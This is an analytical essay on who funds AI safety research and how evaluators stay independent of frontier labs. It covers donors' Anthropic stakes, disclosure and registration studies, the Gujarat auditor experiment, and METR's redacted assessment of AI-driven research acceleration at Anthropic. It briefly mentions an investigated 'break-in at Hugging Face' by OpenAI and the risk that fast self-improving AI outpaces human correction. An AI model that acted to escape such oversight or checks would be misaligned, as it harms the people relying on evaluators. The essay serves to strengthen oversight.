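Coefficient Giving's main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were among Anthropic's earliest investors. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times report quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In early 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling it. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* values the stake at $500 million, and by the share sale in November 2026 it was worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls the shares or what the proceeds will pay for.

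Coefficient Giving also has a family tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested in Anthropic in 2021 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, approached him. The stake has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on these ties, adds that Tallinn led a $124 million funding round and is an observer on Anthropic's board. Some of the essay's figures are unreliable. It gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's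 spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. The total for all causes is about $7 billion, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Other reports confirm Tallinn's investment and Karnofsky's job, but Tallinn's board role would need a better source.

The OpenAI Foundation is much more closely tied to a lab. It holds 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Olson valued the holding at about $130 billion, which implies a total valuation of $500 billion for the company. At the $852 billion valuation that AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports for March 2026, the holding would be worth about $220 billion. Nearly all the foundation's future giving therefore depends on OpenAI's success.

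Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give more than all these donors. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, the 80% they have pledged to charity was together worth about $112 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to the field in 2026. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge.

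Little of this money is available yet. The Associated Press reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, and Anthropic's share prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Anthropic's founders can give away shares without necessarily losing influence over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, owned by the founders together, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A trust chooses a majority of the directors, though, and its members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A charity that accepts a founder's money will still have a donor who helps run a frontier lab.

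Anthropic put the 5% of its shares that it pledged to charity into a Public Benefit Fund. The company owns the fund outright, so a grant from it would still be lab money. When Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Outside safety researchers may receive little of the money anyway, because the company expects to keep much of its safety work in-house.

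### How a donor's shares differ from a lab's grant

A shareholder's gift creates a weaker tie than a grant from the lab itself, mainly because the lab has no part in the agreement.

| Source of the money | Who chooses the projects | Lab's formal power over publication | Who gains if the lab does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | The lab | Some, if the agreement allows it | The lab |
| Donor who owns shares in the lab | The donor and any advisers | None | The donor |
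| Charity that owns shares in the lab | The charity | None | The charity, which has more to give away |
| Employee of the lab | The employee and any advisers | None | The employee |
| Civilian government agency | The agency, usually with outside reviewers | None | Nobody at the agency directly |

The financial interest can still be large compared with the grant. Suppose a donor owns $2 billion of a lab's shares and gives an evaluator $10 million. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the shares fall by 1%, the donor loses $20 million, twice the grant. The donor can't stop the report but can decline to renew the grant.

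If the donor had moved the shares into a charity, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, the charity would lose the $20 million instead. The donor would no longer stand to gain personally, but someone who expects the charity to save lives would still have a reason, and a more sympathetic one, to want the share price to stay high.

Moskovitz and Tallinn have both called for limits on AI development despite owning shares in AI companies. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, telling the BBC "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He would let companies keep using their current models, which could protect today's leaders from newcomers, a motive some critics suspect whenever the industry asks for rules.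 But investors value Anthropic largely for its expected growth, so a halt would probably cost Tallinn a lot of money.

These statements are less informative about the people the two men fund. Unlike a billionaire, a small nonprofit that criticises Anthropic has to worry about next year's salaries and guess what its donor will tolerate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an evaluator doing its donor a favour would be unlikely to do. Someone without these ties would have to score the same companies to find out whether the ranking is too generous.

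A donor's stake in one lab could also make an evaluator too harsh on that lab's competitors. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The main donors behind that grant had backed Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced Redwood's work, but the conflict of interest would have been just as large if Redwood had investigated Anthropic.

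### Donors' rules and their replies to critics

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who assess grants to list relevant financial interests, relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers can then require an employee with a conflict to disclose it to whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. The policy discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bars them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

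A grant officer with a close friend at Anthropic would therefore have to disclose the friendship. But the published summary has no specific rule about the investments of the donors whose money the officer gives away. Those investments are far larger than anything a grant officer is likely to own, and they matter to every grant that might help or hurt Anthropic.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he did not think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A single rejected application is weak evidence for Elmore's charge, because a funder with no shares in Anthropic might also have thought her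 campaign unlikely to work. Better evidence would be a comparison of Coefficient Giving's rejection rates for groups that want to stop the labs and for equally capable groups that want to work with them.

Lab employees' donations raise the same problem more directly. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics see this as motivated reasoning, and a commenter on the EA Forum predicted that industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky has also acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that owns no shares could formally meet that condition even if most of its budget came from shareholders.

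Recipients have handled this differently. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer checked in early 2026. Transformer disclosed that it has a conflict of its own because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Transformer's publisher refuses personal donations from employees of frontier labs.

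### When one donor dominates

Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Its staff now look for gaps in the field and recruit people to fill them, so they decide which organisations exist as well as which ones grow. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that one new employee was expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It also cites a review that found only a few dozen people worldwide making AI safety grants, many of them junior.

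The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, said applicants face "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. A rejected applicant may overrate his own project, but if Coefficient Giving misjudged this one, he had few other funders to ask. Several of the smaller donors also share Coefficient Giving's roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, so they may well make the same mistakes.

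Dependence on a few large grants also makes budgets erratic. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop probably looks worse than it was, since American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. But Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and then one grant from Coefficient Giving brought in about twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024. Coefficient Giving has avoided this kind of dependence with GiveWell, which recommends charities and helped to start Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, cap their support at 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses.

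The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how quickly a major donor can disappear. The fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was sympathetic to effective altruism. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its fraud came to light, nonprofits lost grants they had counted on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost about $32 million a year. Some recipients also faced clawbacks, in which the managers of a bankrupt company recover past payments for its creditors. A charity could therefore have to repay money it had perhaps already spent on salaries.

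Coefficient Giving committed eleven times as much to AI safety in 2025 as the field lost from FTX, so suddenly losing that funding would be much harder to absorb. The new money from Anthropic carries a different risk, because future gifts would shrink with the share price. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the value of the Public Benefit Fund's shares by about $8 billion. But Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, points out that employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their past gifts even if the whole industry collapsed.

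Having more donors will not protect the field from a fall in funding if they all own the same kind of asset. The OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and Anthropic's staff would all have less to give after a crash in AI shares. If a serious accident caused the crash, safety budgets could fall just when governments most wanted the research.

### Is public money safer?

Civilian agencies rarely own shares in the labs, so their budgets don't depend on a lab's success. They can also pay for large projects, as Canada and Germany did when they committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero. But Berger says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and public budgets depend on politics.

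In spring 2025 the Trump administration cut science funding sharply. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had awarded $32 million in mathematics grants by 21 May that year, 72% less than the average of $113 million by the same date in the previous ten years, according to Scientific American. Physics grants fell by 85%. The foundation also revoked more than $14 million it had promised to mathematicians, saying that some awards did not match its current priorities. It cancelled funding for one research symposium four business days before the start. Some researchers could not find out whether they still had a grant because their programme officers had stopped replying.

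The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants, about one-eightieth of the shortfall in new awards. An old and respected public agency had broken promises almost as abruptly as FTX, though without fraud or clawbacks. But public and charitable funders tend to fail for different reasons. An election is unlikely to ruin a foundation, and a fall in AI shares would not directly cut a science agency's grants, so a research group with both kinds of funding is safer than one with two donors who made their money in AI.

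Public and private funding are not always separate, however. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the funding for the British government's Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy helped to pay for an NSF programme on AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes $10.9 million to the NSF programme. A researcher who applies to a public agency to avoid money from the labs or the field's biggest donor may receive it anyway.

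## Which safeguards protect the independence of funded research?

Most funders of AI safety research care what it finds, so researchers need ways to take money without letting the funder influence the work. The easiest is disclosure, where researchers say who funded them and readers are expected to take that into account.

### Disclosure

Readers may not be very good at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined each jar up close sent them a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the person's guess was accurate, others when it was high.

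Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid to get guessers to guess high suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew trusted the advice less, but they did not discount it enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately and earned less than those who did not know, while their advisers earned more. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

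In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private. A lab manager who works with an evaluator every week is therefore more exposed to this pressure than a reader of a published paper, who can usually judge it in private.

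Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often turned down the payment that created it, and then gave better advice. Disclosure rules may therefore do more good before a researcher accepts a grant than after the paper comes out.

Two experiments tested disclosure in research itself. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. When a summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it named the National Institutes of Health. But the doctors discounted well-designed company-funded trials as much as poorly designed ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which reviewers at a medical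 journal would see the authors' conflicts of interest. Across almost 1,500 manuscripts, seeing the conflicts made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings.

Disclosure can make readers too suspicious of good work or have no effect on them. It is still worth requiring, partly because studies of sponsorship bias would be nearly impossible without it. But readers cannot work out from a disclosure statement how far to adjust a paper's conclusion, and disclosure does not reduce the funder's influence over the researcher.

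### Publication rights and registered plans

A right to publish directly limits a funder's influence over research. In 1987 a drug company hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with three competing products. The contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. She found that the four products were equivalent, which threatened sales of Synthroid, the most expensive of them. In January 1995 she withdrew her paper from JAMA shortly before it was due to appear, because the company had threatened legal action and the university would not defend her. The journal published it in 1997.

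Terms that let companies interfere were still common years later. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined the plans for 647 company-sponsored trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. About 70% of the plans mentioned an agreement on publication, and 86% of those agreements gave the company the right to review or reject the manuscript.

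A funder's right to review research before publication need not do much harm if it comes with a deadline and a short list of things the funder may remove. A right to reject lets the funder see the results before deciding whether to allow publication, and some defence contracts give funders similar power. Researchers who are free to publish their results may still be barred from disclosing other information. Epoch AI, for example, could publish any model's score on FrontierMath but could not name the company that had paid for the test.

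Even with publication rights, researchers can choose which results to emphasise once they have seen the data. Registration makes this harder because researchers deposit a plan before they start, stating what they will measure and how they will judge success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute before and after 2000, when registration became standard for them. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found that the treatment worked, compared with only 2 of the 25 later ones. Better routine care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves less for a new treatment to improve. But the drop is very large, which suggests that registration also contributed, as does Oostrom's finding that sponsorship mattered less once leading journals required registration.

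Someone still has to compare the published paper with the study's original plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes planned. They wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Before testing, an AI evaluator could register the choices that leave most room for bias, such as its tasks and its threshold for danger. It would need to deposit the plan under seal, because a lab that saw the tasks in advance could prepare the model for them. A good evaluator also follows up unexpected results, and it could report those extra tests separately so that readers know which tests it had planned.

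### Caps and pooled funds

A cap limits how much of an organisation's income can come from one funder. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and keeps $2.5 million in reserve. If one lab supplies half its income and then withdraws, the reserve covers the gap for six months. If the lab supplies 20%, the reserve lasts fifteen months, long enough to look for another donor. The international ethics code for accountants has a similar rule, which requires an outside review of the audit when a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row.

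Nobody appears to have tested whether capping each funder's share of the budget makes researchers report their findings more honestly. Caps also do nothing about interests that funders share. If five labs each supplied 20% of an evaluator's budget, they would satisfy a 20% cap, but all five might dislike a report recommending slower releases.

Pooled funds prevent contributors from choosing the researchers. In Italy, drug companies must pay the national medicines agency 5% of what they spend on promotion. Since 2005, the agency has used part of the money for trials that companies have little reason to run, such as comparisons between existing treatments, and companies cannot withhold the money if they dislike the results. The agency approved about 150 studies in the first three years.

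A pooled fund cannot be more independent than the people who run it. The tobacco companies pooled money in a research council that they controlled. The frontier labs' AI Safety Fund moved partway toward contributor control when the labs' own association replaced its outside administrator.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing who pays inspectors can change what they report comes from India. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, and decided whether to rehire the same firm.

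Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. With the regulator's help, they randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The new system differed from the old one in four ways.

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
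- Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

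Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Many firms worked under both systems at the same time and became more truthful only under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the result.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its heaviest penalties for extreme cases.

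Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes mainly as a package, so nobody knows how well central payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks might have skipped the site visits. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to reform its audit system in 2015 and start assigning auditors at random.

### What the same system would require for AI

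Labs now choose most of their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Copying the experiment would require a body outside the labs' control, with a list of qualified evaluators and the power to assign any of them to any lab. The evaluators would need security checks in advance, since a lab could otherwise cite confidentiality to reject the ones it feared. A levy on the labs could pay a flat fee for each assessment.

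A second team would then have to repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, which the lab would have to keep available. The sample could be fairly small. If an evaluator skewed ten results in the lab's favour and the second team repeated one test in five, it would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those ten.

Repeating tests works less well for judgements than for measurements. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second instrument, but two honest evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release. One remedy would be to give a second team the same evidence and have it reach a verdict before seeing the first team's. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder, because people may never learn which verdict was right.

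Gujarat's audit system would also be hard to apply to AI because there are only a handful of frontier labs and not many more organisations able to assess them. An evaluator would soon meet the same lab again, which was less likely in Gujarat, with its hundreds of plants and many audit firms. The audits' effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. An accurate report on an AI model may change little if the lab alone decides how to respond.

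### The Health Effects Institute

A joint research body has fewer of these difficulties. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution on health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally supplied about half its core budget and vehicle makers the other half, with each company paying in proportion to its sales. In the 1970s, regulators and companies had distrusted each other's science, and they needed results that neither could dismiss as the other's propaganda.

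The institute's directors come from outside both the agency and the industry. One committee of scientists chooses projects through open competition. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the work and the commentary whether or not the results please its sponsors.

The Health Effects Institute, which is partly funded by vehicle makers, faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. The EPA had based strict new limits on fine particles partly on a Harvard study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities, which found a death rate 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it agreed to let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski in Ottawa checked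 the data against the original records and tried other methods of analysis. In 2000 the team put the difference at 28%, which supported the limits that many companies opposed.

The institute has also published corrections that suited industry. In 2002, scientists it funded discovered that a setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of how much deaths rose with daily pollution. The corrected estimate was about a third lower, and the institute published new analyses of this and other studies affected by the same fault.

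In the first decade of the Health Effects Institute, officials and companies complained that it paid for careful laboratory science that was of little use in setting pollution limits. In the 1990s it moved towards questions closer to policy, which made its work more useful but also gave sponsors more reason to care about its choice of topics. Republicans in Congress never accepted its reanalysis of the Harvard study as a substitute for public data, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. A trusted intermediary is less likely to settle a dispute when some of the parties would rather keep it going.

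The institute is a suitable model for AI research on questions that all labs share, such as whether a method of monitoring AI agents works. It is a less useful guide to testing one company's unreleased model in the weeks before launch. Vehicle makers could accept bad news about diesel fumes partly because it hurt their competitors as well. The public half of the institute's funding also matters, because a body funded only by labs would have no sponsor with the opposite interest.

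### What evaluators have agreed with the labs

AI evaluators have so far protected their independence by refusing payment and negotiating contracts. METR has gone furthest in refusing payment. It says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months (METR's *Updates*), so it can afford this restriction.

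The policy leaves some ties in place. METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units labs use to bill for their models. Its supporters also include donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest investors. METR can accept a grant linked to Tallinn because he is not an insider. It will refuse $1,000 from a junior Anthropic engineer, who is an insider but has far less money at stake.

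In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own staff. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

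Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting company, on terms that give them less access and less freedom to publish. Accenture does not clearly meet this standard of independence, because in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed range of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These agreements go well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice of mostly letting outsiders test early versions of a model before release.

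| | METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | METR takes none | None, but free tokens | METR takes none |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Internal data and interviews | Within a range agreed with each assessor |
| What the lab can cut | Narrow categories set in advance | Any non-public information | Confidential information |
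| Control over publication | No veto | METR could say what kind of evidence was missing | No veto, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people in a company's finance department would normally have to withdraw from its audit. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

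The point about authority is right, and no policy on donations can fix that problem. The point about friendships is harder to judge, since almost anyone who understands frontier models well enough to assess them has worked with people at the labs. METR's published record is some evidence that these ties have not made it reluctant to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared after Anthropic made the argument. It judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

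In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR had taken no money from these companies, but it acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need to stay on good terms with them affected how it ran the exercise, how hard it resisted redactions and how it handled some unflattering claims.

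### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing test of these arrangements was a study METR published on 5 November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speedup matters for safety because AI that builds better AI could leave people very little time to notice and correct problems. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

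METR could publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It could also publish one set of measurements, which showed that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

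METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic cut "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the cuts included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

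Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, and many safety researchers would share it, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would say the same thing. Readers cannot tell the two motives apart, and here both would probably lead to much the same cuts.

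Anthropic's power to cut any non-public information was also much broader than what it described in its October announcement, probably because the study had begun two months earlier. Nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so Anthropic could have removed almost all of it. This power was limited by METR's right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Without that right, readers would have seen a report based mainly on one benchmark index and would not have known that METR had stronger evidence.

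The conclusion was not an especially hard test of METR's independence, because Anthropic was two weeks away from selling shares to the public, and investors may well have liked hearing that it was improving its models twice as fast. A companion review was more awkward for the company. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private document's indicators.

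That small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's review may have hastened this statement, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Either way, nobody outside the company could have compared the two versions of the August document without METR's access and its right to publish.

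Outsiders have found the cause of the acceleration much harder to check than its size. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would also buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. Counting that computing power's contribution separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. If Tadepalli is right, limits on computing power for research would slow the acceleration more than METR's figure implies. METR may have a good answer in the evidence that Anthropic removed, but METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

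Mowshowitz accepts the cuts as necessary to get any report at all, but thinks Congress should ask for the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would obtain the evidence without the company's consent, though legislators might struggle to interpret it or keep it secret. Another option, suggested by the Harvard pollution study, is for a second team, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, to study the full evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and publish its own estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. This would keep the trade secrets from rival labs. For now, the team could do this only if Anthropic gave it access.
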